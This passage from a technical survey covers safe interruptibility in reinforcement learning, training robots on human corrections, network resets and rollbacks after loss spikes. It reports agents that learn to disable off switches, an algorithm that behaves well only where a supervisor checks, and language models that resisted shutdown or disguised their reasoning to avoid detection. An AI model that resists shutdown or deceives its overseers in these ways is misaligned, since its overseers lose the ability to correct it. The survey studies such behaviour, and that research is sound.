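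Because of that last assumption, the person must not override the robot every time while it learns. If the person always forced the turn, the robot would never go forward from the midpoint, and an estimate of that move's value that started at 0 would stay at 0. Q-learning would then value A at 2, and the robot would learn to avoid the override by choosing B, even though Q-learning is supposed to ignore overrides.

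Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ rise slowly. One of their schedules sets it to $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ at the $n$th visit to a state, while the agent makes random moves with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. Even if someone calls for an interruption at every visit, the agent escapes the interruption and moves at random with probability $1/n$. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying every action. If the chance of escape were $1/n$ instead, the sum would never exceed about 2.6, and the agent might try going forward once or twice and then never again.

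Under this schedule, the robot would ignore 10% of calls at the 100th visit and 1% at the 10,000th, because $\theta$ describes whether the agent obeys a call, not how often people make one. Few operators would accept a stop button that unreliable. In practice they may not need to, because an agent that is interrupted only occasionally still has plenty of chances to explore.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose another approach, in which the agent continues its task in a simulation while the real robot obeys the human. They point out that switching off learning during an interruption isn't enough, because an agent whose trial ends early still collects less reward. Their method requires a simulation good enough to replace the interrupted part of the task.

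Safe interruptibility also assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward. If the person turns the robot back because the bridge ahead is weak, but the reward doesn't account for bridges, a robot using Q-learning will keep trying to go forward, however many times it is turned back. To teach the robot about the bridge, someone has to change the reward or use the takeover as a demonstration.

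### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested these predictions on small neural networks. The agent crosses a grid of cells to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at each step. One cell on its way has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent in place until the attempt ends after 100 steps, for a score of −100. The agent can take a slightly longer path over a button that disables the interruption, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

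The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed the software to train on the executed action ("up" in their example) instead of the action the agent had proposed ("left"). Before that change, the software, which was working research code, had the same logging error as the two-route example.

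They also had to switch off a standard feature of Rainbow, multi-step returns. These add up the rewards the agent actually receives over several steps and then add the estimated value of the best next action. With two-step returns, the robot would get either 10 or 2 from Route A, an average of 6, so it would switch to Route B. A team that knows only that its robot uses "a form of Q-learning" therefore can't tell whether the robot will ignore overrides.

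### Modified-action Markov decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Their modified-action version adds a function

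$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who examines what an agent would do elsewhere before letting it act.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Once someone modifies the actions, they come apart.

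| Objective | Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | By the best available action | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa, the same idea as Safe Sarsa | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind | By the action that happens | Allows for later overrides, but not for one at the current step |
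| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | By comparing the total rewards of whole policies | Allows for all of them |

Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's behaviour when its actions are overridden depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, which Leike and colleagues used to explain their results, doesn't predict this behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as off-policy Q-learning, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are also on-policy, each do something different. Empirical Sarsa may not settle on a policy, since its objective sometimes has no solution.

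The main experiment shows how much the objectives can differ. An agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it is placed in the other one. In reality, it receives a reward of 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it receives 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort, which reduces its reward by 3.

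Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards and the 10% swaps.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

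An agent that completed the task in both places and chose reality would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because its attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor. Anyone who selects algorithms by reward alone would choose evolution strategies, even though they deceive the supervisor.

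However, ignoring modified actions is not always desirable. In a second gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaces most of its actions with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. The paper gives inconsistent numbers of runs and steps for these two tests, and individual runs of Virtual Sarsa went back and forth on disabling the off switch, but the general pattern fits the theory.

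Logging the intended action solves the whisky problem, because Q-learning would then learn that "move right" no longer reliably moves the agent right, and would avoid the bottle. A robot with a worn motor also needs its intended actions logged, so that it can learn what its commands now do. The rule of logging executed actions therefore applies only to overrides that the agent should ignore. Since the same robot may have a worn motor and be overridden, it needs the fuller record that Gao and colleagues recommend, which includes both actions and the reason they differ. Business systems that learn from overridden decisions need similar records.

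### Several agents

An agent can also learn from overrides of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car, though never overridden itself, can therefore learn to follow too closely, which prevents Adam from slowing down even when there is snow on the road.

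With several agents there may be no single best policy to converge on, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition. Interruptions must leave every agent free to explore and must not change what it learns from a given state and action. Q-learning agents can meet these requirements if they see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own, because they then mistake other agents' overrides for a change in the world.

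The proof uses two agents that each earn 1 if they pick the same number and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second agent picks 1 in 80% of rounds and chooses randomly between 0 and 1 in the rest, so it picks 0 in 10% of rounds. If a person forces it to pick 1 half the time, it picks 0 in only 5% of rounds. The first agent's choice of 0 then earns 1 half as often, and the first agent can't observe the cause.

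The solution is to tell every agent whenever any agent is overridden, and to drop those steps from training. This works in the paper's model because whether an interruption occurs doesn't depend on how the step turns out, but with a human operator it often does. For example, if the operator stops a robot whenever it starts to slip, dropping those steps leaves training data with no sign that the floor is slippery.

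### From tables to neural networks and language models

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa concern tables, where changing one number does not affect the others. The Rainbow result suggests that the prediction for Q-learning can hold for a small neural network, but it comes from one simple gridworld. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into, and suggest training more often on experience from long uninterrupted stretches.

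Policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and are common in training language models, are a bigger gap in the research. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic one, REINFORCE, in a game that favours the actions the agent is least likely to take. REINFORCE behaved differently from all four other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

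An override can do harm even when the agent isn't learning. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policy keeps a running memory of what it has observed. During an override, the memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose. Collisions became more likely after the drone regained control. The problem resembles integral windup in an industrial controller. The best of three redesigned memories, which took account of the interruption, cut these collisions by 74% compared with the standard design.

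Recent tests of language models mostly examine how a model reacts to interruption after training, rather than during it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request midway. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reviews experiments in which models from several developers resisted shutdown. It cautions that the scenarios were stylised, that the models often suspected a test, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use.

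*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) comes closer to the original problem. It uses a gridworld much like the off-switch one, except that the agent can also refuse to shut down. Penalising refusal gives the agent a reason to take a detour and press the button that prevents shutdown requests, while rewarding acceptance gives it a reason to trigger them on purpose. Hudson instead scores each move by its predicted value if the agent refused, then adds a small bonus for accepting. If the direct path is worth 10 and the detour 9, a bonus of 0.1 makes going directly and accepting shutdown the best option, at 10.1.

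This worked in Hudson's gridworlds. A version written into the prompt also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. But a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the test can't show what a model would learn from repeated overrides during training.

There are also theoretical limits. Hudson notes that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that see only part of their environment and maximise a discounted sum of rewards. It proves that no single reward function can make all such agents accept shutdown, avoid preventing or causing it, pass these traits on to any agents they create, and otherwise pursue their task. The proof does not apply to Hudson's method because that method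 scores each move on its own.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This helps ensure that the stop button works, but the agent can still learn during training to avoid situations where people press it, as the robot does when it switches to Route B without tampering with anything.

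## Using human corrections as training data

After an operator rescues a robot, the recording can become training data. The simplest way to use it is behavioural cloning, in which supervised learning trains a policy to choose the action that a person chose in the same situation. Cloning uses no reward, so it gives the robot no incentive to avoid overrides. However, small errors compound over a long task, and corrections are one way to fix this.

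### How small errors multiply

Suppose a robot threads red and blue beads alternately on a string. It looks at the last bead and adds the other colour, but 1% of the time it repeats the same colour by mistake. If a teacher threads the string and the robot only predicts each next bead, it gets about one in 100 wrong. If the robot threads the string itself, one mistake makes every later bead the wrong colour for its position until the robot makes another.

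With a slip rate of $\epsilon$ and $T$ beads, the expected number of wrong beads on the robot's own string is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) takes this formula from earlier work on predicting sequences. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives the following numbers.

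| Beads | Wrong on the teacher's string | Wrong on the robot's own string |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

On short strings, the number of wrong beads grows roughly as $\epsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length quadruples the mistakes. On very long strings, almost half the beads are wrong, which is about as bad as guessing.

The same can happen in any task where an action affects what the robot sees next. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $\epsilon T^2$, because a mistake can happen at any step and may spoil all the steps after it.

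Recording more demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, and extra laps by a human expert brought no improvement because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against obstacles, and the demonstrations didn't show how to get free.

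### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy do the task, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the policy reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
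5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control a random share of the steps, because a very poor policy may otherwise fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

To see why this works, suppose the bead robot can also see each bead's number. "Use the other colour" and "odd beads are red" fit the teacher's flawless strings equally well, so training on those strings doesn't favour the numbering rule. Once the robot has threaded a flawed string and the teacher has labelled every bead on it, only the numbering rule fits. If the robot still slips on 1% of beads, those slips no longer affect later beads, and a string of 100 has an average of one wrong bead instead of 28.7.

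In general, the total cost $J$ of the learned policy $\pi$ is then at most

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learner meets. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the $T$ replacements adds at most $u\epsilon$.

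For the beads, $u$ is 1. But if one wrong turn takes a car over a cliff, $u$ can be close to $T$, and the bound is no better than $\epsilon T^2$. DAgger therefore needs tasks in which an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. It also needs a policy that can imitate the expert well in all the collected situations, which are more varied than those in the demonstrations. The guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which neural networks generally don't have.

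In the racing game, the policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. An earlier method that also trained on situations the learner itself had reached still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

### Who decides on the takeover

In plain DAgger, a person chooses actions that the robot never carries out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people need to see the effect of their actions to act well. But if they get control at random steps, they experience the switching as a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, and those overcorrections become training data.

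In HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated"), the person takes over when they see danger and keeps control until they hand it back. The software records only these recoveries as new examples. Kelly and colleagues trained policies to steer a real car around simulated obstacles. In the test data, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to prove much, although HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in their simulations.

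The drawback is that someone has to watch constantly and react quickly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot ask for help instead. The robot asks when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task or when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning that several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. The operator sets a budget for these requests. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks when its estimate of risk or unfamiliarity is in the top 1% of what it has seen so far.

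Returning control follows a stricter rule. The robot gets it back only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the human's. This gap between the two thresholds prevents control from bouncing back and forth, and Hoque and colleagues' formula for the burden on the supervisor shows why that matters:

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

Here $C$ is the number of takeovers per attempt, $L$ is the time lost in switching, and $I$ is the number of steps the human controls each time. If 10 steps are lost in switching, four takeovers of 5 steps each total $4 \times 15 = 60$ steps, while two takeovers of 10 steps each total $2 \times 20 = 40$, even though the human controls the robot for 20 steps in both cases. In one study, ten users supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. The robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the users'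 own performance was 58% higher.

### What the learner does with a correction

DAgger and HG-DAgger give every example the same weight. Sirius, the system that *ARMADA* used for comparison, doesn't. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, reasoned that a takeover says something about the steps around it. The human's actions come from exactly the situations that the robot can't handle, so they deserve extra weight. The robot's actions just before the takeover probably caused the trouble, so they deserve very little. Sirius trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

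$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

where the weight $w$ depends on whether the action $a$ in situation $s$ came from a demonstration, a takeover, the moments before a takeover or ordinary autonomous operation. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots.

All these methods imitate people, so they have trouble outperforming the people they imitate. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which adds a reward for finishing the task. HIL-SERL keeps one buffer for 20 to 30 demonstrations and another for the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each. Corrections go into both buffers (Lin, Deng and colleagues, *UniIntervene++*, 2026).

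Storing corrections twice greatly increases their share of each training batch. Suppose the robot has recorded 20,000 steps, of which 2,000 are corrections, and the demonstrations contain another 2,000 steps. If the corrections were only in the robot's buffer, they would make up 5% of each batch. With a copy among the demonstrations, they make up $0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 30\%$.

Luo and colleagues' robots learned to assemble a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, among other tasks, almost all of which took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times faster. In principle, a reward also protects the robot from bad corrections, since an action that doesn't help complete the task gets no reward even if a human chose it. But when the only reward comes at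 the end of the task, the robot may need a lot of practice to learn which corrections were bad.

### How good the corrections are

The 2026 studies suggest that bad corrections are common. In *Q-OIL*'s study of eight people, many human actions were no better than the robot's. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from finishing the task than it started, as estimated by a separately trained reference policy. People also did worse in takeovers than in demonstrations. After an average human action in a takeover, the task would take 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in a demonstration.

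These numbers probably understate people's skill somewhat. Each action was scored against the one a trained policy rated best, so someone who grasped an object from the other side may have lost points for a grasp that would have worked. Participants also steered a simulated arm using two camera views. Still, the takeovers scored worse than demonstrations measured the same way, so the scoring method can't easily explain the whole problem.

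Timing partly explains this. Participants usually waited until the robot had stopped making progress, rather than stepping in after a single bad action, so they took over late and often from an awkward position. In data set aside for testing, a simple rule that looks for stalled progress over nine steps caught 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule that looks for bad individual actions. But over 80% of the stall rule's alarms were false, so people also tolerated many stalls.

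This supports half of the reasoning behind Sirius. The steps before a takeover do tend to be poor, but the steps after it aren't reliably good.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, reports a more severe version of the problem in humanoid robots. To take over, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's pose with their own body and hands while the robot waits. The software then smooths the transition so that the robot doesn't jerk, as bumpless transfer does in an industrial controller. Even skilled operators spent the first moments after taking over hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. A policy trained with HG-DAgger learned to copy all of this and became hesitant too. It did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

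*ROVE* therefore treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. It splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, which ends when the operator starts to make steady progress, and a recovery stage. It then trains a value function to estimate how well things are going in each situation. These estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the data instead of the average. The policy learns from all the actions, but labels mark the most promising 30% as good. During use, the software steers the policy towards actions of that kind.

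Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The boundary between the two stages may also matter. The value function learns from a large penalty that marks the end of the bad stretch. In one comparison, success fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover. With 20 trials each, the difference between 13 and 10 successes could easily be chance.

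*Q-OIL* keeps the task reward and adds a small bonus for each human action, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. As human takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the task reward increasingly determines what the robot learns. However, the robot could learn to get into trouble to collect bonuses. If finishing the task earns 1, each human action earns a bonus of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99, a 20-step takeover would be worth about 1.8, more than finishing. The method prevents this by estimating future value from the task reward alone, so the bonus counts only at the step where the human acts.

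On two difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, *Q-OIL* completed 50% and 70% of attempts, compared with 0% and 30% for a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Each method had only ten attempts at the second task.

The right way to use corrections seems to depend on how good they are. In *Q-OIL*'s tests with simulated helpers instead of humans, HG-DAgger was competitive when the helpers always succeeded and fell behind as they got worse. The amount of training matters too. HIL-SERL learned almost nothing in *Q-OIL*'s tests with real people, which lasted 8,000 or 12,000 steps, but it averaged 83.67% success in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which ran for tens of thousands of steps on most tasks.

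### Letting software choose the moment

If people take over late and hand back control awkwardly, a program can time the interventions instead. In UniIntervene++, a learned scheduler chooses among three controllers: the policy in training, a routine that steers the arm back towards a recorded successful path, and a program of task-specific moves such as reopening the gripper after a failed grasp. The scheduler learns from the task reward, minus penalties for using either of the last two and for staying with one controller for long. A human can still take over for safety.

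Lin and colleagues tested this on five tasks with a real robot arm. The final success rate averaged 89.67%, six percentage points above HIL-SERL. Humans controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. But humans and software helpers together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the robot needed about as much help as it did under HIL-SERL.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the helpers rather than the timing. When Lin and colleagues replaced the learned scheduler with a random choice at fixed odds, success on two of the tasks was 75% and 80%, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the full system. Without the program of task-specific moves, success fell to zero on both. So some of the human effort has probably moved from the operator to whoever prepares that program for each new task.

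A scheduler can also make the robot dependent on help. If a helper is reliable from the start, the scheduler may keep choosing it, leaving the policy with little practice. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve periods in which the policy must work alone. The policy passes a period if it makes enough progress along the recorded path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and a safety failure shortens it. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88.33%. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the solo periods, because every version with a scheduler had them.

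### Measuring success without help

Several of these systems have high reported success rates that include runs with human help. ThriftyDAgger reached 100% success both in simulation and on a physical cable-routing task when the robot could still ask a human for help during use. That result is useful to a factory with an operator on duty, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform without one.

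To find that out, researchers need to test policies without human help, as Ankile and colleagues did, and with any automated helpers switched off too. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a robot arm with demonstrations and corrections, tests its final policies without human help and reports autonomous success, human intervention and efficiency separately. That is a good minimum, but reports should also give the share of steps under automated help. Without it, the 0.77% human control in UniIntervene++ would look like near-independence.

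Measuring how much a person helps also takes more than one number. On *Q-OIL*'s bag-packing task, takeovers during training fell by more than half, from 36 with the comparison method to 17 with the paper's method, but the share of steps under human control fell only from 25.2% to 18.1%. The operator intervened less often but probably for longer each time. A team that counted only takeovers would overstate the reduction in the operator's work, though fewer interruptions are also a relief that the share of steps doesn't capture.

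*ARMADA*'s takeover rate fell by more than twice as much as that of Sirius, but part of the larger fall may reflect its higher starting rate. The rate started higher because the system rewinds the robot to an earlier position when it detects a failure, which initially required more human work.

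## Resetting networks and rolling back training runs

Human corrections improve a robot only if its network can still learn from them. Networks can lose some of this ability during training, and engineers can restore it by resetting some or all of the parameters. Large language models have a different problem. A training run that was going well can suddenly get worse, and engineers then roll it back to a checkpoint from before the trouble. Resets and rollbacks both discard training, but engineers can accept this loss because they still have the data.

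### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

According to *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026), a network has lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network. Researchers have linked this loss to inactive neurons and growing parameters, among other things, but no known cause explains every case.

A deep reinforcement learning agent can overfit its first experiences, learning their accidental details as if they were general rules, and this damages the rest of its learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this primacy bias, after the human tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.

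A replay buffer contributes to this bias because the agent has had more chances to draw old entries than new ones. Suppose the buffer keeps every step and the agent trains on 256 random entries after each new one. By step $N$, it will have drawn an entry from step $k$ about $256 \ln(N/k)$ times. After a million steps, it will have drawn an entry from step 1,000 about 1,768 times and one from step 500,000 about 177 times. The early entries also tend to be the least useful, since the agent could hardly do the task when it recorded them. If its performance stays poor, the new data it collects will be poor too.

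To see how much damage early data can do, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling robots. The agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps of experience, then trained normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. In a less extreme test, an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly on the same task.

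When the researchers gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh parameters, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had collected the data it needed but couldn't learn from it.

### What a reset does

This result suggests a simple intervention:

1. Train the agent as usual, with a replay buffer.
2. At fixed intervals, replace the parameters of the last few layers, or of the whole network, with fresh random values.
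3. Keep the replay buffer.
4. Resume normal training at once.

Nikishin and colleagues tried this with three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Part reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, from numerical measurements | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
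| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets improved the scores, which average the middle half of the results, by 26%, 31% and 34%. The Atari and robot scores use different scales. The SAC result is the least certain because its 95% confidence intervals with and without resets overlap.

Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. They brought no major benefit in making a simulated cheetah run, a task that SAC already learned reliably.

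After a reset, performance can drop sharply before it recovers. On the cheetah task, recovery took a few thousand steps, which does little harm in a simulator. If recovery takes 5,000 steps and resets come every 200,000, the agent spends 2.5% of its time recovering. But a real robot that takes ten actions per second would move badly for more than eight minutes after each reset, and could damage itself or hurt someone.

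The agent recovers quickly because the buffer still holds its experience. When the researchers periodically emptied the buffer, the agent performed much worse. For resets to help, the buffer must also contain something worth learning. An agent learning to swing up and balance a pole reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but made no progress without resets. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. An agent that had never reached the goal would probably have gained much less from them.

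If a robot learns from people, their corrections survive a reset, including the bad ones, as long as the software keeps them in the buffer. Similarly, if the bread shop retrains its ordering model from scratch without correcting the mistyped figure of 1,300 loaves, the new model will learn from that error too.

### Avoiding the drop

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the drop by training two networks. The active network controls the robot, while the passive one learns from the same experience. They swap roles at fixed intervals, and the software resets the newly passive network. In the main experiments, a network receives 100,000 updates between its reset and its next turn controlling the robot.

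The table gives the average reward per attempt over all of training, including any drops, for two of the four simulated robots. Each number is the average of ten runs.

| Robot | Updates per step | No resets | Ordinary resets | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1 | 614 | 527 | 656 |
| Cheetah | 4 | 534 | 618 | 719 |
| Four-legged robot | 1 | 377 | 568 | 618 |
| Four-legged robot | 4 | 241 | 686 | 702 |

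For the cheetah with one update per step, ordinary resets did worse than no resets. The agent probably had little primacy bias to correct at that setting, so the resets caused drops in performance and brought little benefit. AltNet did best in seven of the eight combinations of robot and update rate. In the eighth, the four-legged robot with four updates per step, an earlier method that also uses several networks did slightly better. The paper gives two different averages for AltNet on one of the other robots, 249 and 216, but AltNet ranks first with either.

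The second network's extra parameters don't explain the improvement. When Maheshwari and colleagues shrank both networks until their combined size matched that of a single SAC network, AltNet did about as well as before. Performance fell when they cut the buffer from a million steps to 400,000. It also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, even though the agent seemed to have finished learning by then.

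They also tested PPO, an algorithm that has no replay buffer and learns only from its newest experience. Its performance collapsed after every ordinary reset. With AltNet, it did almost twice as well as it did without any resets, because the newly reset network could learn from the active network's experience before taking control. A reset network therefore needs that experience before it takes control, but the experience doesn't have to be stored in a buffer. The bread shop could likewise keep using the old model for orders until the new one has finished training.

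### Noise and the timing of resets

Real sensors make random errors, which should average out if an agent gives all its data equal weight. An agent with primacy bias gives more weight to the errors it saw first. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) therefore predicted in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that resets would help more as noise increased.

The researchers trained SAC on three simulated robots and added random errors to what the agent observed. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the noise, although resets didn't help on the easiest task. When they added the errors to the agent's actions instead, resets still helped on average, but the advantage didn't grow with the noise. Each setting had only five runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

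To measure plasticity during training, they gave the network a small extra task. They shifted its outputs by random amounts and trained it for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted values. If $L$ is the network's error on this task, its plasticity is

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. On the harder tasks with heavy noise, plasticity fell most at the start of training and fell less after each later reset. One plausible reason is that a network reset late in training starts with a large and varied buffer, while the original network had only a few poor attempts to learn from.

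This suggests resetting often at first and rarely later. Bordne and Biedenkapp mention such a schedule but didn't test it. AltNet declined after its resets stopped, which is a reason not to end resets altogether.

A rival explanation for why resets work involves unstable reward estimates. SAC estimates future reward partly from its own later estimates, so one overestimate can produce larger ones, without limit. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite Hussing and colleagues, who attribute early failures to this instability rather than to overfitting. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's noisiest tests with the four-legged robot, SAC's estimates grew enormously without resets, and training never recovered.

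A reset removes both inflated estimates and overfitted parameters, so we can't tell from its success which problem it solved. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy settings, keeping the estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

### Loss spikes and checkpoints

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss normally falls slowly over a training run, but sometimes it jumps. Many of these loss spikes disappear within a few steps, while others ruin the run.

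When training loss spikes, engineers can resume from a checkpoint, skip the batches of text around the spike or lower the learning rate. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, list these as the usual remedies and cite the reports on Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT, two early large models. They object that these remedies don't address the cause of the spikes.

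The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents these interventions in unusual detail. The report, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Its main training took 450,000 steps in two phases, with 33.5 million tokens per step, or 15.1 trillion in total. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

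A monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. When the loss met a looser rule, staying above 0.95 for five steps in a row and exceeding 0.99 at least once, the program only sent the engineers a message. Like Shewhart's control chart, these rules are meant to keep people from reacting to ordinary variation.

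Fixed limits work only while the normal level of the loss stays the same. At the end of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88. The team then changed the mix of training text, and the loss started at about 1.10 and ended at 0.98. A limit of 0.97 would have been useless in the second phase because the normal loss was already above it. The K2 Team therefore warns that users of the monitor must adjust its limits when the loss shifts.

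Some problems also don't show up in the loss. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores on two tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points without a loss spike. By the next evaluation, both scores were higher than before the fall. Rolling back immediately would have discarded good training.

### More than forty restarts from one step

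Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and soon failed again. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked within the next few steps.

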